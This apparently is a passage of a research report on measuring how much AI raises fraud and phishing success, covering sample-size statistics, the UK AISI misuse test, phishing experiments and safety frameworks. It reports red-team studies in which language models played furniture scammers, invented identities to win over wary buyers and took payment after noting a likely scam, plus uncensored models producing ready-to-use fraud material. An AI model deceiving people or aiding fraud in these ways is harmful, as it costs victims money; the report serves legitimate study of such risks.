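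By the same reasoning, a study with fewer than six victims can't produce a significant result in this test, however many attempts it makes and however effective the AI is. If five people lose money and all five are in the AI arm, the probability is 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold. With six out of six, it is 3.1%.

The simple formula still works well. For a rise from 1 to 10 in 100,000, with 107,000 attempts per arm, the exact test has about 79% power, close to the intended 80%. But the estimate of the effect's size would be very imprecise. With 10 victims in one arm and 1 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio runs from 1.4 to 434. The researchers could conclude that AI helps, but not whether it multiplies the number of victims by 1.5 or by 100.

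### One lure sent to thousands of people

All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but people who receive the same lure tend to respond alike because they are reacting to the same wording. A study that sends one AI lure and one human lure to 2,000 people each gives a good estimate of the difference between those two lures. It provides hardly any evidence about AI lures in general, because two human lures might have differed by just as much.

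The design effect measures how much this clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people who receive each lure. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between lures. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

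Even a small ρ matters when m is large. If the average click rate is 4%, a ρ of 0.01 means that individual lures' click rates typically differ from that average by about two percentage points. The table shows how this affects a study with 20,000 attempts per arm. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the lowest click rate with AI that the study could reliably distinguish from 4%.

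| Lures per arm | People per lure | Effective sample per arm | Lowest detectable click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 100 | 15.5% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 950 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 200 | 6,700 | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 4.6% |

Sending the same lures to more people soon stops helping, because the effective sample can't exceed the number of lures divided by ρ. With ten lures, that limit is 1,000. To detect a rise from 4% to 5%, the researchers would need at least 68 lures per arm, no matter how many people received them.

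When losses are rare, ρ is tiny, but a lure may go to a million people. If the standard deviation of success rates across lures is about equal to their mean, the design effect is roughly one plus the expected number of victims per lure. A study therefore needs twice the sample if each lure is expected to produce one victim, and eleven times the sample if each is expected to produce ten. This makes 71 victims much weaker evidence if they come from two lures than if each comes from a different lure.

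Lures by the same writer also form a cluster. A hundred lures by one copywriter show how AI compares with that copywriter, who may be better or worse than a typical criminal. Employees at the same workplace form a cluster too, because one who spots a fake email may warn the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report intraclass correlations for this reason, and later studies can use them to plan their sample sizes.

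### When a study finds no difference

Researchers have to guess the success rate before they can choose a sample size, and a wrong guess can leave a study too small to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The team calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At a baseline of 6.6%, the formula above gives a sample size of about 320 people per arm to detect a doubling of the success rate, four times as many as took part.

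The test of the main result gave a P value of 0.759, which is far from significant but doesn't show that the two groups were equally capable. There is some evidence of a benefit in the same trial, where the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people had finished, the team added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with enough participants.

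Low power is common in this kind of research because large studies with human participants are expensive. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept that small studies can be informative, and ask researchers to state what a study does and doesn't have the power to show. Researchers running a phishing study could write, "With 100 people per group, we would probably have missed a doubling of the click rate from 4% to 8%."

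A study that aims to show that AI makes no important difference needs an equivalence test. The researchers decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example any uplift ratio between 0.67 and 1.5. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a ratio of 1.5 or more and one to rule out a ratio of 0.67 or less. If both succeed, the researchers can say the two rates are equivalent within those limits. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range. If only an increase would be worrying, the first test is enough.

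Whether the laboratory trial establishes equivalence depends on the limits chosen. Its 95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, fits inside limits of 0.2 and 5, so the trial is good evidence that language models did not change novices' success rate by a factor of five or more. The interval extends beyond limits of 0.67 and 1.5, so the trial doesn't establish equivalence within that range.

Showing equivalence takes even more data than finding a difference. Suppose AI has no effect on a fraud with a success rate of 1 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio lies between 0.67 and 1.5, a study would need about 104 victims in each arm, or 10.4 million attempts per arm. If the study measured clicks instead, at a rate of 4%, it would need about 2,500 attempts per arm.

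### Planning for a fivefold increase

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so studies of harmful uses of AI should have at least 95% power at the 5% significance level. The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example an uplift ratio of 5 or more. They also recommend equivalence tests for non-significant results.

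Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the first factor in the formula from 7.85 to 13.0. The table lists the attempts needed per arm.

| Uplift ratio | Baseline of 4% | Baseline of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 487,000 |
| 2 | 910 | 3.9 million |
| 1.5 | 3,080 | 13 million |

For click rates, the fivefold target is easy to reach. But a study with 101 people per arm could follow the advice exactly and still have only about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling of the victim rate from 4% to 8%, and about a 10% chance of detecting a rise to 6%.

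A fivefold threshold is too high for fraud. It may make sense for a weapon that almost nobody can build, because a 1.5-fold rise in a tiny probability might still leave an attack very unlikely. In mass fraud, a 1.5-fold rise in the success rate means 50% more victims. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in internet crime losses for 2024, and a 50% increase in all of those losses would add $8.3 billion a year if nothing else changed. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the number five only as an example. Their general rule is to plan for the smallest effect that matters, which for fraud is a much lower ratio.

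Their own review of earlier studies is also evidence against the number. It lists public experiments on how language models affect people's performance at harmful tasks, mostly in biology, some with as few as eight participants per group. The reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5, well below five, though most compare task scores rather than success rates and so can't be converted directly into numbers of victims.

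Vaccaro and colleagues also treat an infinite ratio, where people achieve nothing without AI and something with it, as a sign that AI has created a new capability. They have in mind people who couldn't do the task before. In a fraud study, a zero in the control group usually means only that the sample was small. If the true success rate is 1 in 100,000, a control group of 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of producing no victims. A single victim in the AI group would then make the measured ratio infinite.

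*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, because mistaken findings set bad precedents in a young field. It recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which at 80% power requires about 70% more attempts than the usual 5%. It allows looser thresholds for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group, but 1,000 is a large sample only when the outcome is common. The choice between the two approaches affects the sample size much less than the choice of ratio. At a baseline success rate of 1 in 100,000, planning to detect a ratio of 1.5 instead of 5 requires 27 times as many attempts.

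### The precedent from advertising

Advertisers face a similar problem, since they also send cheap messages to millions of people and need only a few to respond. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertisements. In one of their examples, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 in profit, so the advertisement breaks even when one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it.

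Their typical campaign costs 14 cents per person. During the campaign, the average person spends $7 at the shop. The standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. To return 25% on its cost, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 5%. With 200,000 people divided equally between those who see the advertisement and those who don't, a test would fail to detect the effect of this very successful campaign 74% of the time. With two million people, it would fail about 5% of the time.

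Only three of the 25 real experiments had enough power to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median campaign would have needed to be nine times larger to do so. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. The journal version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval for the return more than 100 percentage points wide.

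Fraud losses vary even more than retail sales. For the retailers, the standard deviation of sales was about ten times the mean. At a fraud success rate of 1 in 100,000, the standard deviation of losses per attempt is 316 times the mean, even if every victim loses the same amount. Fraud researchers are looking for larger effects, perhaps a doubling instead of a 5% rise, which partly makes up for this. By the standards of the first table, the retailer needs about 720,000 people per arm and the fraud researcher needs 2.4 million.

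A study that measures money lost instead of counting victims needs even more attempts, because a few victims lose far more than the rest. If the standard deviation of losses among victims is three times their average loss, comparing total losses takes ten times as many attempts as comparing numbers of victims. Total losses matter most, but a single large loss can decide the result.

Lewis and Rao also note that when a weak test does find an effect, it tends to exaggerate it. Suppose a phishing study has 100 people per arm, AI truly doubles clicks from 4% to 8%, and the control group produces the expected four clicks. An exact test would then find a significant difference only if the AI group produced at least 13 clicks, so any significant result would show AI more than tripling clicks. If journals mainly publish significant results, a reader of several such studies would conclude that AI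 is much more effective than it is.

Large datasets without random assignment don't solve the problem. Advertisers often choose people who are likely to buy anyway. If those people were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than others, that difference would be 600 times the effect needed to break even in the half-cent example. Fraudsters also choose their targets. A comparison of victims of AI-assisted and ordinary fraud could easily reflect differences in the targets or in the criminals' experience, and even a slight difference could outweigh the effect of AI.

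The clustering problem limits what a study can gain by pooling many campaigns. A test can distinguish two advertisements only if they perform very differently, but if advertisements differ that much, the average of past ones is a poor predictor of how the next will perform. Lewis and Rao call this a catch-22, and it applies equally to lures.

They expect the largest firms to gain an advantage from experiments, because only those firms have enough customers to learn much. The largest fraud operations may have the same advantage. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 takes 4.7 million messages, which would cost an experienced spammer about $235 at the $50 per million recipients quoted earlier, and the spammer would see every payment. An academic researcher could perhaps afford the messages but couldn't let anyone lose money, so has to measure something other than the loss.

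## Model tests, red-team studies and laboratory uplift trials

Researchers can avoid the huge samples and the harm to victims by leaving out real targets. In model tests and red-team studies, they ask an AI for criminal help and grade its answers, or have it try to defraud another AI. In laboratory uplift trials, people do a task with or without AI. These methods measure what AI does for the fraudster, so any conclusion about victims is an inference.

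### Grading the help a model gives

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money. AISI wrote each scenario for three kinds of attacker: a person with few technical skills, a person who knows programming or security, and an organised group.

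Each run consisted of 12 fixed requests, two for each of six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false identities, engaging the target, avoiding detection and scaling up. One version of each run stated the criminal purpose openly, and another gave an innocent-sounding reason. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the grading scales. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded 20,088 responses from 1 to 6 on two scales. The actionability scale measures how ready the material is for use in a fraud, and the information access scale measures how far the response goes beyond what a web search would find.

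| Score | Actionability | Share of responses | Information access | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
| 3 | Customised draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Information organised more efficiently than by manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material or tools | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find information | 7.5% |

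Mai and colleagues conclude that the models provide "minimal actionable information" to criminals who make little effort to get around the safeguards. UK AISI's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, goes further, describing most responses as creating "the same level of risk" as a basic internet search.

The choice of model had the largest effect on actionability. Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning retrained to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their responses were ready to use. The model with the highest predicted actionability was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Larger and newer models did not score consistently higher. UK AISI concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk of misuse.

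The test has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses images or video. The newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Nobody measured what a person could find with a search engine, so the comparison with web search rests on the experts' judgement. On actionability, the automatic grader agreed less closely with human experts (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the experts did with one another (0.85).

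### From a score to a number of victims

A fraudster doesn't need most of a model's responses to be useful, because one good lure can be sent to a million people. The best response a criminal can get with reasonable effort therefore matters more than the average response. If each request to an uncensored model had an independent 22.5% chance of producing something ready to use, nine requests would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

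The average also depends on which models the researchers included, but a criminal would choose whichever model helps most. Of the 30 model settings that Mai and colleagues list, 17 are versions of Claude, including the model with the lowest predicted scores.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of efficacy uplift. A model that writes a flawless parcel scam on request scores at least 4 for actionability, but it adds no victims if the fraudsters already had an equally good text. A model that refuses 99 requests and answers the hundredth with a lure that doubles the success rate would get a very low average score, but it could still double the number of victims.

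The scores are more useful for comparing safeguards. The requests are fixed, so the institute can repeat the test on new models and see whether they refuse less often. A fall in refusals would be a reason to look for changes in actual fraud, but it wouldn't show how large any changes were.

### AI as the scammer

A model can also run a scam itself. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ten models would. In the scam it used, which is common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace, a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, of the security company F-Secure, told each model to play the seller and get the buyer to send $70, or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery. Squire didn't use the word "scam" in the instructions or try to disable the models' safeguards.

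The same model also played four buyer characters. The credulous buyer would pay once it knew where to send the money. The "progressive" buyer also wanted a delivery date and stable terms, and the cautious buyer wanted some reassurance, such as a split payment. The guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, 1,200 in all.

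The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, and Muse refused or warned the buyer in 55, but the other eight models played the seller in almost all of theirs. When the model played the seller, the first three characters paid 87–92% of the time and the guarded buyer paid 21% of the time. Some models persuaded the guarded buyer by inventing a name and phone number.

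In 472 conversations, the seller identified the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. In 133 of these it took the money anyway, sometimes after reasoning that it intended to deliver the furniture. Some models protected the buyer without refusing. Claude Opus refused or gave a warning in only 7 conversations, but in another 88 it agreed to take no money until delivery. Counting only refusals would make Opus look much more dangerous than it was, so Squire recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money.

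*FraudBench* (2026), by Wei and colleagues, also measures how readily models behave fraudulently. As Squire describes it, each scenario is a single exchange with a user, scored on the model's response, not on what happens to a victim. The scores can show whether a model will deceive, but not whether it would keep up the deception until somebody paid.

OpenAI's MakeMePay measures persuasion. One model plays a con artist and another plays a target who has just received $100. The test records how often the target pays and how much. OpenAI has published results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Google DeepMind's Money Talks also uses a task about giving away money. Both tests can rank models by persuasiveness, at least against other models.

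None of these payment rates applies to people. Squire's buyers were designed to be persuadable. They were instructed to want the furniture and accept a delivery fee, and were told what would convince them to pay. They also knew they were in a simulation. Because each model played both buyer and seller, a high payment rate may reflect the model's gullibility as a buyer as much as its skill as a seller.

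The cost figures depend much less on how gullible the buyers were. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. At 1.5 cents per conversation, a scammer who collects $35 from each victim covers the AI's cost if about one conversation in 2,300 ends in a payment. The table compares this with a person who spends 15 minutes on each conversation at the Russian wage used earlier.

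| Who runs the conversation | Cost per conversation | Payments needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at the measured cost | 1.5 cents | 1 in 2,300 |
| AI, if real buyers make it ten times as expensive | 15 cents | 1 in 230 |
| A person, for 15 minutes at $5.47 an hour | $1.37 | 1 in 26 |

Even with the tenfold allowance, the AI can profit at one-ninth of the success rate the person needs. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding buyers and moving the money. Squire's test covered only the conversation, with no real listing, marketplace account or payment.

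### Laboratory uplift trials

Model tests show what an AI will produce, but not how much it would help a person. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that reports of red-team studies rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools. Laboratory uplift trials make that comparison by having people attempt the same task with and without AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone, as well as people alone and people with AI. If the AI alone does as well as people with AI, the people are only passing on its work. This matters for fraud because a scammer who adds nothing to a conversation can leave the AI to run thousands of them.

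Researchers developed these trials mainly for dangers such as biological weapons, where the worry is that even one novice could become capable. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time.

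The team concluded that the task was too easy, because most of the control group eventually completed it, which left the AI group little room to do better. The supervisors had also helped people who got stuck. The team argues that almost nobody should be able to finish a good task without AI.

Fraud fails this requirement because it is already easy to attempt. Suppose 95 of 100 people without AI can write a usable scam email within an hour, and 97 of 100 with AI can. The uplift ratio for completing the task is 1.02, which looks negligible. But if the email takes 20 minutes without AI and 2 minutes with it, the second group can write ten times as many emails in the same time. A trial that recorded only whether people finished would not measure this difference in speed.

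General advice on these trials could discourage researchers from recording speed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against relying on measures such as speed, because AI can improve them without making people more skilled. That makes sense in a study of whether doctors diagnose better, but a fraudster who works ten times faster can find many more victims without becoming more skilled.

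For ethical reasons, researchers must also use a harmless substitute for the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25, which means it accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. That may be enough to tell whether a novice could become dangerous, but it is a weak basis for estimating whether AI raises a scam's success rate by 20% or 50%.

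### Safety frameworks and the EU code of practice

The same emphasis on severe harm appears in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. Vaccaro and colleagues quote earlier commitments by OpenAI to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making biological threats, by Anthropic to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and by Google to track help with "high impact cyber attacks". These commitments don't cover ordinary fraud, so a model could make romance scams ten times cheaper to run without meeting any of their criteria.

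Some frameworks have broader aims. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the company's goal as reducing "severe, large-scale harms to people, property, and society", whether from malicious use or loss of control. A million thefts of $70 would be a large-scale harm, totalling $70 million, but its severity depends on whether the company adds the thefts together or considers each one separately.

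AI companies can follow a European Union code of practice to meet their obligations for the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Fraud is not listed separately.

Mass fraud could still come under the code in two ways. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes using deception or personalised targeting to influence the behaviour of large populations, which describes some mass fraud fairly well. Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four the code names. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, refers to economic security and states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A widely available model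 can help more fraudsters and so increase the volume of fraud.

However, the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The small uncensored model in the AISI test was more helpful to fraudsters than much larger ones, so a company could argue that fraud isn't specific to advanced models and falls outside the definition. The counterargument is that advanced models can run long conversations without supervision, which the AISI test didn't measure.

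Fraud will almost never cross a threshold defined by whether a novice gains a new ability or whether a single incident causes enormous damage. It could cross one based on expected yearly losses, since even a 10% rise in the FBI's 2024 total for internet crime would come to about $1.7 billion.

### Do these studies miss volume?

These studies may understate the risk of AI-assisted fraud because most of them examine one task by one attacker. They can show that AI makes the task possible or improves the result, but they hold the number of attempts fixed. Little help per task implies little risk only if that number stays the same. If AI made attempts no more successful but allowed five times as many, there would be up to five times as many victims, and a study that held the number of attempts fixed would find an uplift ratio of 1.

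*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, already drew this distinction by listing personalised fraud and easily scaled fraud as separate risks. The AISI paper also cites research that criticises capability tests for ignoring costs, barriers to entry and scalability. One of its own six stages is scaling up, but the score for that stage reflects the quality of the model's advice, not how many more people a criminal could reach.

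The test also can't show how many new fraudsters AI attracts. Scores were nearly the same for the unskilled individual, the skilled individual and the organised group. If the same assistance helps beginners more, AI could bring in many new fraudsters, but only if a lack of assistance had kept them out.

Some model tests involve more than one attacker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulate groups of AI agents that work together on 28 kinds of online fraud, and study whether collaboration increases the risk. Such a simulation can explore the effect of more attackers, but its results still depend on how the simulated targets and platforms behave.

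#### Time and cost per task

One reply is that laboratories can measure the things that determine volume. Squire's test, for example, reported the cost of each conversation. In the 2024 spear phishing study described earlier, the AI roughly matched the human expert on clicks but took one minute per email instead of 30. It therefore allowed 30 times as many emails in the same time, a gain that click rates don't measure.

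The AISI results showed "limited" help, but about a third of the responses could still save a criminal some time. A quarter scored exactly 3 for information access, which means that they organised information more efficiently than manual research would, and another 7.5% scored higher. The test didn't record how much time the responses would save.

This reply rebuts the claim that laboratory studies can't capture volume. It is a weaker defence of the studies researchers have run, because many report a score or a success rate but no time or cost. Leaving these out could also affect forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, to avoid running a new trial each time. If a new model had the same scores as the old one but cost a tenth as much, that method would predict no change.

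Measurements of time and cost also show only the potential for more attempts. How much a time saving increases the number of attempts depends on which tasks take up the fraudster's time. If a group spends 30 minutes writing a parcel scam and sends it to a million phones, cutting the writing time to one minute saves only 29 minutes per million attempts, so the volume hardly changes. A romance scam takes hours of conversation with each target, so automating those conversations could multiply the number of targets.

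Good evidence suggests that conversation with victims takes a lot of labour. UN investigators, whom Squire cites, estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to run online scams from compounds in South-East Asia and elsewhere. Criminals would hardly need so many if writing messages were the main task. The objection that laboratory studies miss volume is therefore much stronger for long scams than for bulk phishing, where sending another copy already cost almost nothing.

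#### Delivery and cashing out

Another reply is that text was never the main limit on volume. Herley's version is that money mules are scarce, and phone numbers and accounts that platforms don't close can be just as scarce.

Suppose a marketplace scammer spends eight minutes per target on conversation and two minutes on listings, accounts and payments. The scammer can handle six targets an hour. If AI takes over the conversation completely, the scammer can handle 30, a volume uplift of 5. The uplift can't go any higher while the other tasks still take two minutes. If platforms close accounts so quickly that the scammer can reach only nine targets an hour, the uplift falls to 1.5.

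A laboratory could measure the eight minutes but not how quickly platforms close accounts. This reply therefore limits what anyone can conclude from a cheap conversation, including Squire's. An uplift of 1.5 would still mean 50% more victims if the success rate held, so the reply doesn't show that volume stays the same. The limits may also change. OpenAI reports that an investment scam operation, very likely based in Nigeria, asked OpenAI's model how to advertise to wealthy people in Latin America on social media and avoid the platforms' restrictions. The request shows that criminals want AI's help with delivery too, but it doesn't show that they got useful help.

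#### Filters that react to volume

More attempts also attract more attention, because spam filters learn from repeated messages and platforms remove accounts that many people report. SaferAI's simulated experts gave a similar reason for expecting few extra attempts per attacker. If detection rises with volume, a laboratory estimate that multiplies attempts by a constant success rate would overstate the harm.

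However, filters have to react very strongly to cancel a large increase in messages. In the parcel scam described earlier, 30% of messages arrived. If AI helped the group send ten times as many and the filters responded by letting through only 10%, 3.3 times as many messages would still arrive. To keep the number constant, the filters would have to let through only 3%. None of the studies described here includes a filter that responds to volume, so they provide no evidence on how close real filters come to cancelling such an increase.

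The strength of the reaction also depends on who makes contact first. In bulk phishing, the fraudster sends the first message, so phone companies and email providers can see a sudden surge in messages. In the marketplace scam, buyers write first in response to a listing. One listing can attract many buyers without any bulk message for a filter to catch, so the platform has to recognise the fraud from the listing, the conversations or later complaints.

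## Small experiments with human targets

Researchers have run a handful of experiments to test how real people react to a lure, which laboratory studies leave open. They sent volunteers AI-written messages and recorded how the volunteers responded. Most of the experiments had between 20 and 110 participants, so they can detect only large differences in frequent outcomes. Their results have still shaped much of the public discussion of AI and fraud.

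### Spear phishing emails to 101 people

The best known of these experiments supplied the click rates for the profit estimates described earlier. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). They recruited volunteers through university mailing lists and campus flyers, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. Nobody told them that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would record clicks.

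The researchers randomly divided 101 people into four groups. One group received a generic spam email, and another received an email written by human experts. For the third group, an AI researched each recipient online and wrote a personal email. The fourth group received the same kind of AI-written email after a person had checked and sometimes edited it. The researchers measured whether recipients clicked the link.

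| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human editing | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The AI's emails clearly did better than the generic email, with an uplift ratio of 4.7. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.5 to 14, because the control group had only three clicks.

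Heiding and colleagues also conclude that the AI performed on par with the human experts. The two click rates are almost identical, but groups of about 25 people give very imprecise estimates. The AI's true click rate could be about 26 percentage points above or below the experts', a ratio between 0.6 and 1.7. An equivalence test with the limits used earlier, 0.67 and 1.5, narrowly fails because the 90% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.53. Even those limits are generous, since they treat 50% more victims as an unimportant difference. To have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25, a study would need about 290 people per group. The team had planned for 100 to 125 participants in total because it expected a large effect, and this was enough to distinguish the AI from spam but too few to show that it equals an expert.

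A formatting mistake may also have contributed to the match. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The click rate for the AI's emails was 1.4 times that 38%. With so few people, both the gap between the two versions and the match between the AI and the experts may be due to chance.

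Everyone in the expert group received the same email, so the experiment compares the AI with one piece of human writing. The experiment also made the AI's research easier, because the volunteers had supplied the affiliation and field that the AI needed to find the right person.

### The email that the AI had to beat

The control email was a generic offer of a research workshop that charged a fee. Heiding and colleagues adapted it from real spam and softened the wording until every email program they tested accepted it. They expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click.

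This choice affects the ratio in a way that's hard to correct for. Ordinary spam often gets blocked, so the AI's advantage per email sent could be larger than 4.7. But successful criminals presumably use lures that get past filters and have already worked on other people. The same AI emails have an uplift ratio of 1.0 when measured against the human experts instead of the adapted spam. The number of clicks is also tiny, so one more click on the control email would have lowered the ratio from 4.7 to 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7.

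An earlier experiment by the same group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), had a different result. Among 112 participants, 19–28% clicked on the control emails, 30–44% on emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% on emails that people wrote using a method based on the psychology of phishing. The click rate for GPT-4's emails was 1.1 to 2.3 times the control rate.

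Heiding and colleagues treat the later experiment as evidence that AI has improved. It probably has, since far fewer of the newer AI's emails needed substantial editing. But the click rates for the control and human-written emails both fell between the two experiments, which better AI can't explain. The participants or the comparison emails must have differed too, or chance played a part, so the rise in the AI's ratio isn't a reliable measure of how much AI improved.

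### From an experiment to a claim about crime

In its annual security report, Microsoft (2025) reported click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for "standard attempts", and wrote that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones* quotes both passages. All three numbers match those in the 2024 preprint and almost certainly came from it.

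Microsoft's company announcement *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) says that criminals' AI-enhanced campaigns "now achieve a 54 percent click-through rate". If the number comes from the preprint, it means that 14 of 26 university volunteers clicked, and no criminal sent any of the emails. PC Gamer's headline changes "standard" phishing to "human" phishing. *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones*, a news article about the experiment itself, makes the same change, although the human experts in that experiment did as well as the AI.

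Microsoft gives a different figure in its web summary, saying that AI-driven phishing is three times as effective as traditional campaigns. That is closer to the result of *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a trial with 7,700 people in which clicks nearly tripled.

The 50-fold increase in profit comes from the model described earlier, not from observed earnings. When the profit without AI is close to zero, small changes in the assumptions can change such a multiple greatly. In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues lowered the assumed foreign wage from $5.47 to $2.25 an hour, which turned the human expert's loss of $2.00 an hour into a profit of $1.20 at the middle conversion rate. The AI earns $98.00 an hour on the same assumptions, about 82 times as much. At the highest conversion rate the multiple is 36, and at the lowest the multiple is meaningless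 because the expert still loses money.

### Text messages ranked on paper

Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, compared messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah. They recruited targets through personal contacts, flyers and mailing lists. Forty-one targets supplied details about their work, hobbies and social media posts, and 25 of them came to an interview about a month later. The 99 students who wrote messages had studied phishing or deception. They had 15 minutes to write up to four messages each and received extra credit for taking part.

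Each of the 25 people saw 12 personalised text messages on paper, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages and marked the point at which they would stop clicking. There was no live link, so the study measured what people thought they would do.

By this measure, they would have clicked on 28% of the AI's messages and 21% of the students', a ratio of 1.3. The difference was not significant (P = 0.182). If all 300 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be 0.9 to 2.0. The subject of the message made more difference than whether the AI or a student wrote it. They would have clicked on 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% about social media posts.

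The team also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gave an 80.3% probability that AI's messages have better odds of getting a click than humans' messages, and a 19.9% probability that the odds are more than 50% better. When the university publicised the study in September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases". This confuses how sure the researchers are that AI is better with how often it wins. With enough data, they could be 99% sure that AI is better even if its click rate were only 1% higher.

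The study also began about three years before the announcement, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026). It compared GPT-4 with students in a hurry, so it is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 compare with professional fraudsters.

### Older volunteers

Older people are a frequent target of fraud, so their responses matter more than those of students. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. The volunteers agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three AI-written phishing emails.

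Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the participants (95% confidence interval 6–18%), or 4.5% of the 268 emails (about 3–8%). Heiding and Lermen describe these people as "compromised", but the experiment measured only clicks, and nobody gave away a password or money. The experiment can't provide an uplift ratio because no group received human-written emails.

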